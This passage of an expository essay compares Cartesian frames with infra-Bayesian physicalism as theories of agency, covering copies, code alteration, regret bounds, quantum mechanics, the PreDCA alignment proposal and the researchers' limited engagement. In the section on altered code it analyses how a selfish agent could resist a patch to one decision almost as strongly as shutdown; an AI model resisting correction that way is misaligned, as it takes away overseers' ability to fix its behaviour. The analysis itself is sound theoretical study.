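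*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this makes agency a property of a perspective rather than of the system, and therefore not an objective feature. It proposes three ordered classes of information processing and reserves genuine agency for systems capable of the highest class.

The objection is weaker than it sounds. Velocity also depends on a frame of reference, but an object's velocity is a fact once we have chosen one. Similarly, whether {00, 10} is controllable is a mathematical fact about each matrix. However, we can convert velocities between any two frames of reference. Whether the duplicate would have chosen differently if the agent had seems to have only one answer, yet the joint and separate frames imply different ones.

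Physicalism treats that question as factual. A hypothesis specifies whether the duplicate's choice depends on G, and it can be right or wrong. But how the universe is described still matters, as it did for the lamp with a hidden memory cell. If the duplicate tosses a coin and the hypothesis leaves out the agent's digit, the 2025 bridge transform implies that the universe doesn't run G.

Moreover, physicalism establishes that the universe runs a given program, not that the program is an agent. Kosoy and Appel's measure of intelligence comes closer to identifying agents, but it depends on the choice of loss function. If the loss is always zero, every rival policy does as well as the program, and the program scores 0. Suppose instead that the universe runs a program on twenty inputs, the program outputs 0 on each, and the loss is 0 if all twenty outputs are 0 and 1 otherwise. A rival that picks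 each output by tossing a coin does as well with probability 2⁻²⁰, so the program scores 20, even though it is no more intelligent than the broken thermostat.

Drawing rival policies from a simplicity prior would lower the score of "always 0", because it is one of the simplest policies. But a program with a long, arbitrary list of outputs would still score well on a loss that rewards exactly that list. So the measure also needs a limit on which losses count as goals.

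### Are options assumed or derived?

In a Cartesian frame, the modeler lists the agent's options as rows. "Infra-Bayesian physicalism" also fixes a set of possible actions in advance, but the consequences of each action follow from the hypothesis. The actions remain real alternatives only because the agent has Knightian uncertainty about its own output.

For example, if both bodies run G and the agent already knows that G outputs 0, asking what happens if G outputs 1 leaves only the contribution that gives zero weight to everything. That contribution has an expected loss of 0, while choosing 0 in the prisoner's dilemma has a loss of 2, so the impossible choice looks better.

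So physicalism derives options from physics plus an assumption about what the agent doesn't know, which replaces Garrabrant's assumption of free choice. This resembles the suggestion, from the discussion of *Knowledge is Freedom*, that an agent "could" do whatever some proof process can't rule out.

We can read a frame off a physicalist hypothesis by making each policy a row. If both bodies run G, this gives the joint frame. If the duplicate tosses a coin, however, the hypothesis doesn't determine the columns. One could label them "the duplicate chooses 0" and "the duplicate chooses 1", as in the separate frame, or "match" and "mismatch":

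| | Match | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 00 | 01 |
| **1** | 11 | 10 |

If the columns are equally likely, then for each of the agent's choices, both frames give the same probabilities. But suppose the agent chose 0 and the duplicate's coin also gave 0. If the agent had chosen 1, the duplicate would still have chosen 0 in the separate frame, but would have chosen 1 in the new one. A frame has to specify what the duplicate would have done, while a physicalist hypothesis only has to give the probabilities that follow from each output, so it assumes less in this respect.

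### Teams and overlapping agents

Teams are easy to handle with frames but difficult with physicalism. Garrabrant's tensor operation combines two agents into one that can do whatever the two could do together. Applying it to the agent's separate frame and the duplicate's corresponding frame gives exactly the team frame with four rows and one column.

Teams can also overlap. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara each choose 0 or 1. The frame for the team of Ana and Ben has four rows and two columns, with one column for each choice by Cara. The frame for the team of Ben and Cara also has four rows and two columns. Both teams control Ben's digit, but this causes no conflict because the two frames are separate descriptions of the same eight worlds.

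In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents that use separate frames both choose 1 and lose 4 each, while the team could choose 00 and lose 2 each. Philosophers generalize this point in the independence thesis, which holds that rational individuals can form irrational groups and irrational individuals can form rational ones. Garrabrant and colleagues propose using frames to study it, because one can then apply the same standard of rationality to a group and its members. In social choice theory, members and group rank the same list of alternatives, whereas a team in a frame can have options that none of its members has.

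Game theorists also have a tool for this, the effectivity function, which lists the sets of outcomes each coalition of players can force. In the example, the agent alone can force seven sets, and the team can force all fifteen non-empty ones. *Modal Extensions of Łukasiewicz Logic for Modeling Coalitional Power* (2014) builds a many-valued logic for reasoning about such powers. But an effectivity function records only what each coalition can force, so, like worst-case values, it can't show everything an agent observes.

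In physicalism, an agent is a program that receives a history. Several programs can each compute part of an action, so one could represent Ana and Ben as a single agent that produces two digits. But these programs would share one history, and Ana and Ben may see different things. Physicalism also has no counterpart to the subagent relation, which would connect the team's program with Ana's.

Kosoy told Filan that physicalism probably adds little to the study of several interacting agents, because one can first study them as agents with boundaries. She made an exception for agents that have no contact. In her example, one agent likes apples but lives in a universe better suited to growing bananas, and another is in the opposite situation. Each could grow the other's favourite fruit if it expected the other to do the same. How much weight each should give to the other's universe depends on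 the prior, and she expects physicalism to help there.

### Copies, and agents that may not exist

Frames have more trouble when the agent and its duplicate might never have existed. The world without them is n, so the joint frame gains a column in which both entries are n. This column removes all eight controllable sets, as the possible meteor strike did for the umbrella agent. Someone has to delete the column by hand to recover them.

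A physicalist agent doesn't need this step, because a hypothesis under which the universe never runs G adds the same loss to both options. In the prisoner's dilemma, if the agent gives probability one half to a universe without itself, the difference between the two expected losses halves, but the same option is still better.

Physicalism has more trouble counting copies of the agent. If both bodies run G on the same input, the physical state contains two digits, but each reveals the same fact about G's output. One body alone would also reveal that fact, so the agent's loss doesn't depend on whether there are two bodies or one.

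Kosoy defends this by arguing that the number of copies isn't well defined. She asked Filan to imagine running an AI on a computer with thicker wires. The wires contain more material, but it seems odd to say there are now more copies of the AI. She makes a similar point with her example of the two servers. Copies with different experiences still count separately, since they correspond to different inputs.

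A physicalist agent gives a universe with ten copies of itself no more weight than an otherwise equally likely universe with one. Many philosophers who work on anthropics, the study of how to reason from one's own existence, would disagree. Some hold that the agent is ten times as likely to find itself in the universe with ten copies.

The thick-wires argument shows that no sharp line separates one copy from two, which makes it awkward to build the number of copies into a basic theory. But it doesn't show that caring about the number is a mistake, since many useful quantities have unclear boundaries. It can be unclear whether a hill has one peak or two, yet some mountain ranges plainly have more peaks than others. Someone who cares about the number of copies could likewise say that two robots in different cities are two copies, and that the wires are a borderline case.

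Kosoy has also studied copying in infra-Bayesian agents that keep a boundary. Suppose many robots each toss a fair coin, and each robot that gets heads makes one copy of itself. About two-thirds of the resulting robots remember heads. If the robots copied themselves after tails instead, about one-third would. The frequency that a typical robot remembers therefore depends on what the robots did after the toss, and in general no ordinary Bayesian hypothesis can describe this. Kosoy argues that an infra-Bayesian hypothesis can, for any fixed way of weighting the copies. She compares the weightings to frames of reference, which brings her close to Garrabrant's view of agents.

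Frames don't specify how to count copies either. A frame's worlds can record the number of bodies, so a frame can represent an agent that controls how many duplicates there are. But whoever describes the worlds has to decide when two machines count as separate copies.

### An agent whose code someone alters

Now suppose that someone may rewrite the program in the agent's body so that it always chooses 1, while the duplicate keeps running G. The rows are the two possible outputs of G:

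| | No alteration | The agent's body altered |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 00 | 10 |
| **1** | 11 | 11 |

The controllable sets are {11}, {01, 11}, {00, 10} and {00, 01, 10}. The agent still controls the duplicate's choice, since it can ensure or prevent {00, 10}. But it no longer controls what its own body does, because it can't ensure that the first digit is 0. This makes sense if an agent is a set of options rather than a particular object. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* explicitly doesn't assume that an agent is an object that persists over time.

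Physicalism gives a similar result with probabilities. Suppose the alteration has probability 0.3. If G outputs 0, the world is 00 with probability 0.7 and 10 with probability 0.3. If G outputs 1, the world is certainly 11. The two outputs never lead to the same world, so the universe certainly runs G, at least in the duplicate. Without the duplicate, the body would choose 0 with probability 0.7 if G output 0, and would always choose 1 if G output 1. The distance between these distributions is 0.7, so the probability that the universe doesn't run G can be as high as 0.3.

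It is less clear whether the altered program is still the same agent. Kosoy told Filan that being modified is a special case of being destroyed. But not every rewrite destroys the agent. If the new program always gives the same outputs as G, and the hypothesis implies this, then a body that runs the new program also reveals G's outputs. The universe still counts as running G, even if none of the original code remains. An agent that hasn't worked out that the two programs are equivalent may not be able to conclude this.

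Suppose a patch changes only one of G's decisions. Every later history in the patched body then contains an action that G wouldn't have chosen. Under Kosoy and Appel's fair condition, those histories aren't real memories of G, even though the patched program makes the same choices as G from then on. A selfish agent would count the rest of its life as missing and, under the 2021 loss, assume the worst about it. It could therefore resist a patch that fixed one bad decision almost as strongly as it would resist being switched off.

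In frames, the closest thing to a rule for this situation comes from commitments. If the alteration only removes options, the altered agent is a subagent of the original. If it also adds options, this rule doesn't apply, and the modeller has to decide whether the two frames describe the same agent. Physicalism has a stricter test, but only a selfish agent has to care about the result. An agent that wants gliders can accept any patch that leads to more kinds of glider, even if its original program doesn't survive.

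## What each theory has proved, and what it has been used for

The table lists what each theory needs, what its authors have proved and what they have left open.

| | Cartesian frames | Infra-Bayesian physicalism |
|---|---|---|
| **What someone must supply** | The possible worlds, the options on each side, and the world each pair leads to | The agent's source code, a set of programs, a prior over hypotheses and a loss function |
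| **Beliefs** | None | Sets of contributions on program outputs and physical states |
| **Goals** | None, though the worlds can be utilities | A loss that depends on which programs the universe runs and what they output |
| **Learning** | None | A proposed definition, without a proof that any agent meets it |
| **Main theorems** | No fact is both controllable and observable; every subagent is a multiplicative subagent of an additive one; over time, an agent can only lose control and gain observations | How the bridge transform behaves under refinement and mixing; agreement with an agent that has a boundary, for selfish agents in ordinary environments |
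| **Size of the sets** | Any | Finite in 2021, with a later proposal for infinitely many programs |
| **Computing cost** | Simple checks on a matrix that may be enormous | Unknown, and enormous if one applies the definition literally |
| **Left open by the authors** | Deriving time from the matrix alone; probability and a full treatment of utility | Regret bounds, agents of unlimited intelligence, the simplicity prior |

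### Theorems about what an agent could do

All the theorems about frames concern an agent's options. Decision theorists mostly study how to compare the acts available to an agent, but Garrabrant and colleagues wanted a theory of the acts themselves. Anyone who wants to state a theorem about belief, learning or good choice in terms of frames must therefore add something to them.

The utilities in the driver's frame are enough to rule out the highway, because the country road is better in any weather. But they don't settle whether she should take the country road, which is worth 6 in any weather, or the seaside road, which is worth 1 in rain and 7 in sun. If we leave out cloud, the seaside road is better only if the probability of rain is below 1/6. A frame doesn't contain that probability, so we can't use it to judge whether she chose well between these two roads.

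One could attach a probability to each column, which gives an ordinary decision table, or judge each row by its worst entry, in which case the driver takes the country road. Stuart Armstrong, an alignment researcher, translated frames into his own "generalised models", which combine a set of worlds with probabilities. But a theorem about learning that used such additions would depend mostly on probability or learning theory, and the frame would only supply the table.

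Garrabrant and colleagues wrote their 2021 paper for philosophers. Besides small worlds and group rationality, they suggested using frames to study the evolution of language. Some philosophers model this evolution with simple signalling agents that combine into a hierarchy and develop more complex signals together. Frames might help explain when we can treat such a community as a single learner made of subagents. The paper presents all three topics as possible applications of the theory, not as solved problems.

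"Cartesian world models" is a related project in AI safety that doesn't use Garrabrant's matrices or morphisms. It adds internal states to a standard model of an agent behind a fixed boundary, and classifies agents by what their utility depends on. For example, a paperclip maximizer's utility depends on the state of the environment, while a "twitch-bot's" depends only on its own action of twitching. The proposal lists as one of its problems that the boundary belongs to the description and not to the world.

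### What could a physicalist agent learn?

A physicalist agent has beliefs and a loss function, so one can ask whether it learns to act well. Kosoy and Appel's 2021 paper doesn't answer this. It doesn't prove a regret bound, which is a limit on how much worse a learning agent does than one that knew the true hypothesis from the start. It also doesn't prove that their measure of intelligence has no upper limit. Kosoy and Appel suggested starting with an easy case, in which an experiment that adds little loss reveals the true hypothesis.

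Without such an experiment, an agent may make a mistake it cannot undo. Suppose a robot has to pull one of two levers, and hidden wiring determines which one will destroy it. If the robot pulls the left lever with probability q, its chance of destruction is q under the hypothesis that the left lever is the destructive one, and 1 − q under the hypothesis that the right one is. At least one of these chances is 0.5 or more, so no learning algorithm can guarantee low regret under both hypotheses.

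Now suppose the left lever is wrong if the thousandth digit of π is odd, and the right one is wrong if it is even. The robot can calculate the digit before it touches anything. Kosoy later based a definition of learning on this difference. Her agent learns about the outputs of programs, while its prior about the physical universe stays fixed. (She has also renamed the theory "Formal Computational Realism".)

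The agent in her proposal has three parts:

- The **Simulator** is a computer that runs whatever programs the Learner requests, such as rough simulations of possible plans.
- The **Learner** studies the results and, at the end of training, writes a program for the Controller.
- The **Controller** runs that program in the outside world, where it receives observations and takes actions.

During training, the agent makes no observations of the outside world. The Learner succeeds if, as computing time grows, the resulting agent does almost as well as one that already knew the relevant facts about programs. In the limit, it acts like an ideal planner with the same prior about physics. The Controller's program can still respond to new observations, but more training won't correct a bad prior about physics.

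This definition ignores the side effects of the Simulator's work, so that the Learner can experiment freely. Like the exemption for a trusted computer, this is an exception to the rule that it doesn't matter where a computation runs. Kosoy defends the exception by arguing that we should judge an agent by its decisions, not its thought process.

Randomness causes another difficulty. A Learner often has to test a sample of cases, and it must pick them at random, because otherwise the worst case would be a program that behaves well on exactly the cases it tests. But if the universe contains many copies of the agent, some copy will probably draw a misleading sample, and a physicalist can't dismiss that copy as unlikely. Kosoy therefore lets the agent count as following a slightly different policy, at a price:

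$$\text{loss assigned to } \mu = \min_{\pi}\left[\text{loss of } \pi + d(\pi, \mu)\right]$$

Here μ is the agent's randomized policy, π is any other policy, and d is the total variation distance between them. Suppose μ draws a misleading sample with probability 0.001, which leads to a loss of 1, and otherwise has no loss. A policy that never draws such a sample has a loss of 0 and is at a distance of 0.001 from μ, so μ has a loss of at most 0.001, however many copies there are.

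Kosoy presented this as a definition and didn't show that any algorithm satisfies it. She also left open whether the definition should cover hypotheses in which beliefs about programs don't separate from beliefs about physics in this way.

### Regret bounds for agents with a boundary

A year after the 2021 paper, Kosoy wrote that she had mostly worked on regret bounds for infra-Bayesian agents with a boundary, and had made little progress on physicalism's open problems. The work on regret bounds has since produced several theorems.

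Most of them concern **robust bandits**. In a bandit problem, named after slot machines, a learner picks one of several options, called arms, in each round. In a robust bandit, each hypothesis h gives every arm x a set h(x) of probability distributions over outcomes. Nature may pick any distribution from the set, and may change its pick from round to round in response to what the learner has done. The learner then sees the outcome y and works out its reward r(x, y). Its regret after T rounds is

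$$R_T = T V - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(x_t, y_t)\right], \qquad V = \max_x \min_{P \in h(x)} \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P}[r(x,y)]$$

V is the most that someone who knew the true hypothesis could guarantee in one round. Suppose the farmer faces the same choice for 100 seasons, and the probability of hail can be anything from 0.1 to 0.6 each time. Harvesting early guarantees 60 a season, so the benchmark is 6,000. A farmer who doesn't know this range, and earns 5,700 while learning it, has a regret of 300. If every season has a hail probability of 0.1, a farmer who always waits can expect 9,000, so the regret is negative.

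*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) proved a regret bound for hypotheses that place linear constraints on the probabilities of outcomes. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) improved that bound and added one for agents that move between states. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gave a learner that also runs in a reasonable time for a special linear case.

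| Year | Setting | Growth of regret | Runs in polynomial time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Linear constraints on the probabilities of outcomes | Z²√(WT) | No guarantee |
| 2025 | The same | Z√(WT) | No guarantee |
| 2025 | T episodes of H steps each, with S states and A actions | H√(S³AT) | No |
| 2026 | Linear constraints on the average outcome, with arms and outcomes that each fill a ball | √T | Yes |

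Z is the dimension of the space of hypotheses, and W is the dimension of the space in which the constraints take their values. The table leaves out logarithmic factors and some factors that depend on the geometry of the constraints. All four bounds grow like √T, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. For agents that move between states, the best earlier bound grew like T^(2/3), which is 10,000 after a million episodes, compared with 1,000 for √T.

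#### A market of hypotheses

Appel and Kosoy get their bounds using a prediction method that resembles a betting market and works when each hypothesis allows a whole set of distributions. Each hypothesis has a bettor, who bets against the market's prediction whenever the hypothesis excludes it. An additional, pessimistic bettor wins if the market's prediction of reward is too high. The algorithm sets the prediction so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. If the predictions kept contradicting a true hypothesis, its bettor would eventually hold more than the total wealth, which is impossible. The predictions therefore can't stay far from what the true hypothesis allows.

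The method covers a wide range of problems, but it isn't computationally efficient. No one yet knows whether any polynomial-time algorithm achieves a √T bound in this setting when the agent moves between states.

#### A fast learner, and how little one can change

Kosoy and Pathak's learner keeps a set of average outcomes that it assumes nature can produce, and it picks the arm whose worst case within the set is best. The set starts very small and leaves out many of nature's options, so the learner at first overestimates what each arm guarantees. If the chosen arm does as well as expected, the learner loses little. If not, the learner has found something new that nature can do, and it enlarges the set. It needs only about log T enlargements in total.

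The simplest version plays an arm for a fixed block of n rounds before it checks the average. Its regret is roughly n + T/√n, so the best block length is about T^(2/3), and regret grows at the same rate. The better version checks after every round and ends the block as soon as the evidence is strong enough. If λ is the regret allowed in each block, the total regret is roughly λ + T/λ, which is smallest when λ is √T. Kosoy and Pathak proved the T^(2/3) bound mostly by themselves. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra then used their notes to improve it to √T.

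No learner can improve on √T by more than logarithmic factors, because the setting includes ordinary linear bandits, for which this limit was already known. The problem becomes NP-hard if the outcomes fill a simplex instead of a ball, if the arms fill a general polytope, or if the constraints take a slightly more complicated form. The simplex case is important because the probability distributions over any finite list of outcomes form a simplex. In all these cases, finding the best arm is hard even for someone who knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak also give an example in which finding the best arm is easy but learning is still hard.

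#### A working program

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first program that implements an infra-Bayesian agent. The program handles only decisions in which the situation is the same each time. A belief is a set that can contain infinitely many probability distributions, but the program stores only the set's corners, as one can store a polygon as a list of its corners.

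The agent also has to update its beliefs without undoing its earlier plans. Suppose a hypothesis gives rain a probability of 0.3, and the agent's policy would earn 10 in sunshine. When the agent sees rain, it multiplies the hypothesis's weight by 0.3 and adds a constant of 0.7 × 10 = 7 for the sunny outcome that didn't happen. It then ranks its remaining options as it would have before seeing the weather. If it only applied Bayes' rule to each distribution in the set, that ranking could change.

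Aryal and colleagues found that their agent had lower worst-case regret than classical learners in an environment with Knightian uncertainty. One would expect this of an agent that chooses by the worst case, so the result mainly shows that the method works in practice. In Newcomb's problem, the agent also took only the opaque box, the choice with the higher reward.

### What would have to change

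Some of these bounds already apply to physicalist agents. Kosoy and Appel proved that a selfish physicalist agent has the same loss as an agent with a boundary if its hypothesis is a translation of an ordinary environment. Regret bounds compare losses, so they carry over to the physicalist agent, at least if it doesn't randomize and has finitely many actions and observations. This result is of limited interest, though, because every hypothesis it covers describes a world that already has a boundary.

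For other hypotheses, a bandit learner has advantages a physicalist would lack. It sees each outcome and can work out its reward, whereas a physicalist that wants gliders may never find out whether some distant computer is running one. A bandit learner also gets a fresh start every round, because nothing it does changes the set from which nature picks, while a physicalist lives through one history, in which an early mistake may be permanent. Kosoy's definition of learning avoids this second problem by training the agent on computations, but a proof would then have to cover a learner whose evidence consists of simulations.

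Someone also needs to find families of physicalist hypotheses that are simple enough to study. For agents with a boundary, linear constraints and small sets of states provide such families. For the physicalist case, Kosoy and Appel suggested physical systems that move randomly between states, with probabilities that depend on the outputs of programs. No one seems to have proved a regret bound for such a family.

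#### Computing cost

The bridge transform would also be hard to calculate. With three programs that each output 0 or 1, there are 8 computational universes, 256 possible sets α, and about 17 million (8⁸) functions s to test. With ten programs, there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible sets α, more than 10³⁰⁸. Shortcuts may exist, as they did for the single program and the lamp, but the general complexity of the transform is unknown.

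Frames grow just as fast when written out. Over three cycles, the thermostat has about 2.1 million policies, but many of them produce identical rows. Merging repeated rows and columns leaves 128 rows and 16,384 columns in a frame that allows every deterministic environment. A computer can easily check what the thermostat controls and observes in a frame of that size. Over ten cycles, the merged frame has 2¹⁰²³ rows.

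#### Infinitely many programs

The definition of a frame places no limit on the number of options or worlds. In 2021, physicalism covered only finite sets, although an agent with an ordinary computer could run infinitely many different programs. Kosoy later proposed a way to include infinite sets of programs. The difficulty is deciding which functions s, which change the outputs of programs, the bridge transform should use.

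One natural choice is continuous functions, for which each new output depends on finitely many old ones. Kosoy found that this leads to problems, so she also requires each old output to influence only finitely many new ones. A function that swaps the outputs of two programs meets both conditions. A function that replaces every program's output with the first program's output is continuous but fails the added condition, because one old output determines infinitely many new ones. She calls a set of outputs with this structure a "profinite field space". If there are finitely many programs, every function meets both conditions.

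### Physicalism applied to quantum mechanics

In the Copenhagen interpretation of quantum mechanics, a system can be in a superposition of several states until an observer measures it, and then it collapses into one of them. This gives the observer a special role that it doesn't have in other physical laws. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* removes the collapse. In its model, the agent consists of a policy and a memory tape, and the agent and its environment evolve together as one quantum system. The Born rule, a standard formula, gives the probabilities for any single measurement of the whole system. The model doesn't specify how the results of different measurements are correlated.

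The smallest example has a qubit, a quantum system with two basic states, in an equal superposition of 0 and 1. The agent reads the qubit and then does *a* or *b*, neither of which affects the qubit. Let |0a⟩ be the state in which the qubit is 0 and the tape records that the agent saw 0 and did *a*. If the agent's policy is always to do *a*, the whole system ends up in the state (|0a⟩ + |1a⟩)/√2.

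Now consider a measurement that tests whether the whole system is in the state

$$v = \frac{3|0a\rangle - |0b\rangle + |1a\rangle + |1b\rangle}{\sqrt{12}}$$

To find the probability of a "yes", we multiply the matching coefficients of v and the system's state, add the products and square the sum. For "always *a*", this gives (3 + 1)²/24 = 2/3. The results for all four policies are:

| The agent's policy | Probability of "yes" |
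|---|---|
| Always *a* | 2/3 |
| *a* after 0, *b* after 1 | 2/3 |
| *b* after 0, *a* after 1 | 0 |
| Always *b* | 0 |

A "yes" is possible only if the agent does *a* after seeing 0, so a "yes" shows what the agent's program outputs on that input. So if the agent always does *a*, the universe runs the agent's program on "0" with probability at least 2/3. Under the Copenhagen interpretation, the agent sees 0 with probability only 1/2.

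The difference arises because the copy of the agent that saw 0 and the copy that saw 1 can both exist. A measurement that tests for the state (|0a⟩ + |1a⟩)/√2 gives "yes" with probability 1 for "always *a*", 1/4 for each of the two mixed policies, and 0 for "always *b*". Given these probabilities, the bridge transform allows a probability of at most 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2 that either copy is missing. The result resembles the many-worlds interpretation, in which every outcome occurs in some branch of the universe, but it also gives probabilities for which copies exist.

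The model agrees with standard quantum mechanics where the evidence is strongest. If the Copenhagen probability of an observation is close to 0, physicalism allows a probability close to 1 that no copy of the agent makes it. If the Copenhagen probability is close to 1, the agent is almost certain to make the observation. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* also proves that if the agent can always get from any state to any other, the best achievable long-run average loss is the same under both interpretations. The losses can differ if the first measurement has permanent consequences, because a selfish physicalist gives extra weight to its better-off copies.

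The two interpretations lead to different actions in a thought experiment called Wigner's friend. The friend measures a particle inside a sealed laboratory and then acts, and Wigner measures the whole laboratory from outside. If the friend believes her measurement collapsed the particle's state, she will predict the wrong probabilities for Wigner's result and may choose the wrong policy. A physicalist friend treats herself as part of the quantum system, so her predictions match Wigner's.

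However, the model starts with the universe already divided into agent and environment. It shows that infra-Bayesian physicalism can handle quantum probabilities, but doesn't test whether the theory can find an agent without being given that division.

### Physicalism applied to AI alignment

Kosoy has also used physicalism in a proposal for making an AI pursue its user's goals. She first called it PreDCA, for "precursor detection, classification and assistance", and later Physicalist Superimitation. In PreDCA, the AI looks for agents among the programs the universe runs, especially those whose choices determined whether the AI would run. It then identifies its user among them, infers the user's goals from how the user's program behaves, and acts on those goals. An AI with a fixed boundary would find this difficult, because its hypotheses describe only its own actions and observations. But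 the proposal inherits the monotonicity principle from the 2021 theory, and it recognizes agents and their goals with a measure of intelligence that can give high scores to trivial programs. Kosoy described PreDCA as an informal demonstration of what physicalism could do, and at the time considered it the most promising approach to alignment she knew of.

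## Why the two lines of research rarely engaged each other

Garrabrant and Kosoy both wanted to replace the cybernetic model, and they published their proposals about a year apart. Both had ties to MIRI and posted their work on the AI Alignment Forum. Yet they seem to have said almost nothing in public about each other's theories.

### The public record

*Introduction to Cartesian Frames* doesn't mention Kosoy or infra-Bayesianism, and it appeared too early to discuss physicalism. Kosoy and Appel's 2021 paper on physicalism doesn't mention Cartesian frames or factored sets. It uses the word "cartesian" many times to describe agents with a fixed boundary, and it rejects the assumption that the boundary is fixed. Garrabrant uses the word for a boundary that anyone can redraw.

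More than fifty later posts and comments link to Garrabrant's first post on frames. They include Critch's series on boundaries and Armstrong's translation of frames into generalised models, but no post about infra-Bayesianism. Garrabrant's *Finite Factored Sets* (2021) has about 70 comments on the forum, none by Kosoy. Much of that discussion is about whether "before" in Garrabrant's theory means time or causation, a question not closely related to Kosoy's research.

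The clearest reference either researcher makes to the other's theory is Kosoy's remark about Cartesian frames in her work on ambidistributions. Garrabrant seems to have made no comparable remark about infra-Bayesian physicalism, though a short comment on a busy forum is easy to miss.

In an April 2022 interview, Filan asked Kosoy whether anyone else's research fitted well with infra-Bayesianism or physicalism. She said she was "not super aware" of any that obviously did, then mentioned a post by Demski about getting an AI to report honestly what it knows. Demski had asked what honesty means if the AI and its user each describe the world from their own point of view, and had mentioned computationalism as a possible answer. Kosoy thought physicalism could make that answer precise, because two agents with different senses can still agree or disagree about which programs the universe runs and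 what they output. She didn't mention Cartesian frames. Earlier in the interview, she had given Orseau and Ring's work as her example of a previous attempt to remove the fixed boundary.

So the two theories are connected mainly through other people:

| | Frames and factored sets | Infra-Bayesianism |
|---|---|---|
| **Alexander Appel** | Garrabrant thanked him in the first post on frames; he extended factored sets to infinitely many factors | Wrote the physicalism paper with Kosoy, and later work on regret bounds |
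| **Abram Demski** | Wrote *Embedded Agency* with Garrabrant, who also thanked him in the first post on frames | Debated infra-Bayesianism with Kosoy in 2021 |
| **Daniel Filan** | Interviewed Garrabrant; extended factored sets to countably infinite sets | Interviewed Kosoy twice |

### Appel's work on factored sets

Appel, who posts as Diffractor, published *Countably Factored Spaces* in September 2021, a few months before infra-Bayesian physicalism appeared. Garrabrant had listed infinite sets as a topic for further research and suggested three ways to handle them. Appel worked out a version close to one of these.

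Some ways of sorting an infinite set into groups cause difficulties. For example, if we sort the numbers from 0 to 1 into fractions and all other numbers, every number in one group has numbers from the other arbitrarily close to it. If we then treat each group as a single point, no neighbourhood separates the two points. Appel allows only groupings in which such a separation is always possible, and only spaces that are suitably compact and have a notion of distance. With those restrictions, Garrabrant's definitions of history, orthogonality and time carry over almost unchanged, and a space can have infinitely many factors, but only countably many.

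Appel could prove only half of Garrabrant's main theorem in this setting, namely that orthogonal variables are always independent. The proof of the other half, that variables independent in every suitable distribution must be orthogonal, relied on properties of polynomials that no longer hold with infinitely many factors. Filan had separately extended the theory to countable sets, which can have only finitely many factors, and both halves hold there.

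Simple ignorance can't explain the silence. Appel, who co-wrote the physicalism paper, knew Garrabrant's newer theory well enough to extend it and had talked with him about the older one. If Appel saw a useful connection between physicalism and either theory, the paper doesn't mention it.

### Demski and Kosoy on counterfactuals

The longest exchange between the two groups took place in 2021, when Kosoy commented on a post by Demski about counterfactuals, the "what if I did this?" questions that an agent asks when it chooses. They discussed infra-Bayesianism in detail and brought up Garrabrant's work on logical induction, but not Cartesian frames. Logical induction, which he developed with colleagues in 2016, describes how an agent can improve its beliefs about mathematics by thinking for longer. It treats beliefs as market prices, which are reasonable if no trader from a certain class can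 make unlimited profits at little risk.

One of their disagreements was about a puzzle called Troll Bridge. A troll blows up a bridge only if an agent crosses it and the agent's system of logic is inconsistent. An agent that works by proof concludes that crossing would destroy the bridge, using an argument from Löb's theorem much like the one in the five-and-ten problem. It therefore doesn't cross, even though its logic is consistent and the bridge is safe.

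Demski thought a solution should "respect logic", for instance by giving probability 1 to anything the agent can prove within some limit, and pointed out that infra-Bayesianism doesn't require this. Kosoy asked for a specific scenario in which an infra-Bayesian agent would do badly as a result. Demski didn't have one and didn't claim one existed. An infra-Bayesian agent might well learn to cross the bridge by discarding hypotheses that perform poorly. But Demski also wanted to understand how an agent that does reason logically should think about the bridge, which a learning algorithm doesn't explain just by getting across.

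They also disagreed about how beliefs may change. Someone can sleep on a question and wake up with a firmer opinion without having learned any identifiable new fact. Logical induction allows for such changes. Kosoy thought her own framework could too, if the agent has a computer on which it runs programs and treats the results as evidence. She doubted that beliefs should be judged by whether traders could exploit them, since in most situations no such traders exist. She thought the rules for good beliefs should follow from what helps an agent act well.

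Demski suspected that a broader theory would include both approaches, perhaps as a market with a gap between buying and selling prices. For example, the farmer who thinks the chance of hail is between 0.1 and 0.6 might pay up to 0.1 for a ticket that pays 1 if it hails, but sell one only for 0.6 or more. Kosoy said she would be convinced by a theory that kept all the good properties of infra-Bayesianism and allowed more kinds of goals. She didn't think logical induction did this, and Demski agreed that it didn't yet.

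Four years later, Appel and Kosoy used something like a betting market to prove regret bounds for sets of distributions, though it is unclear whether this debate influenced them. The debate still shows that researchers from the two groups could have a productive technical discussion when they shared a problem. Garrabrant was less interested in this problem. In June 2021, he told Filan that Demski was building on logical induction more than anyone else, whereas he himself wanted to go back a step. Logical induction takes time for granted, he said, and "I don't know what time is yet".

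### Different questions

Neither Garrabrant nor Kosoy seems to have explained publicly why they didn't discuss each other's theories. Any explanation is therefore an inference, although their comments about their own work support some explanations.

The most obvious explanation is that the theories answer different questions. Frames describe what an agent could do, while physicalism is about what it should believe and choose. Knowing which sets of worlds an agent controls wouldn't help Kosoy much in proving that the agent learns to avoid a bad outcome, and a regret bound wouldn't help Garrabrant describe how a team relates to its members.

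This explains why neither needed the other's theorems, but it doesn't fully explain why they didn't compare their theories, because their ambitions overlapped. Garrabrant wrote that frames were "intended to supersede" the cybernetic model, while Kosoy and Appel presented physicalism as a complete replacement for it. Kosoy also saw the problems MIRI worked on as part of her own subject. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), she said that infra-Bayesianism solved Newcomb's problem and a large class of similar problems that MIRI had written about. In her view, earlier proposals had never been fully formalized.

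### Different mathematics and tests of success

Garrabrant and Kosoy also had different ideas about what would count as progress. Garrabrant wrote in *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* that the new perspective seemed more important to him than the mathematical structure. He hoped for a decent-sized group of researchers who would find frames as natural to use as the cybernetic model. To build that group, he asked for collaborators, gave talks and held weekly office hours.

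He told Filan that he often works with ideas he knows to be wrong in places, as long as they keep generating good new ones. If fixing such an idea makes it less fruitful, he undoes the fix.

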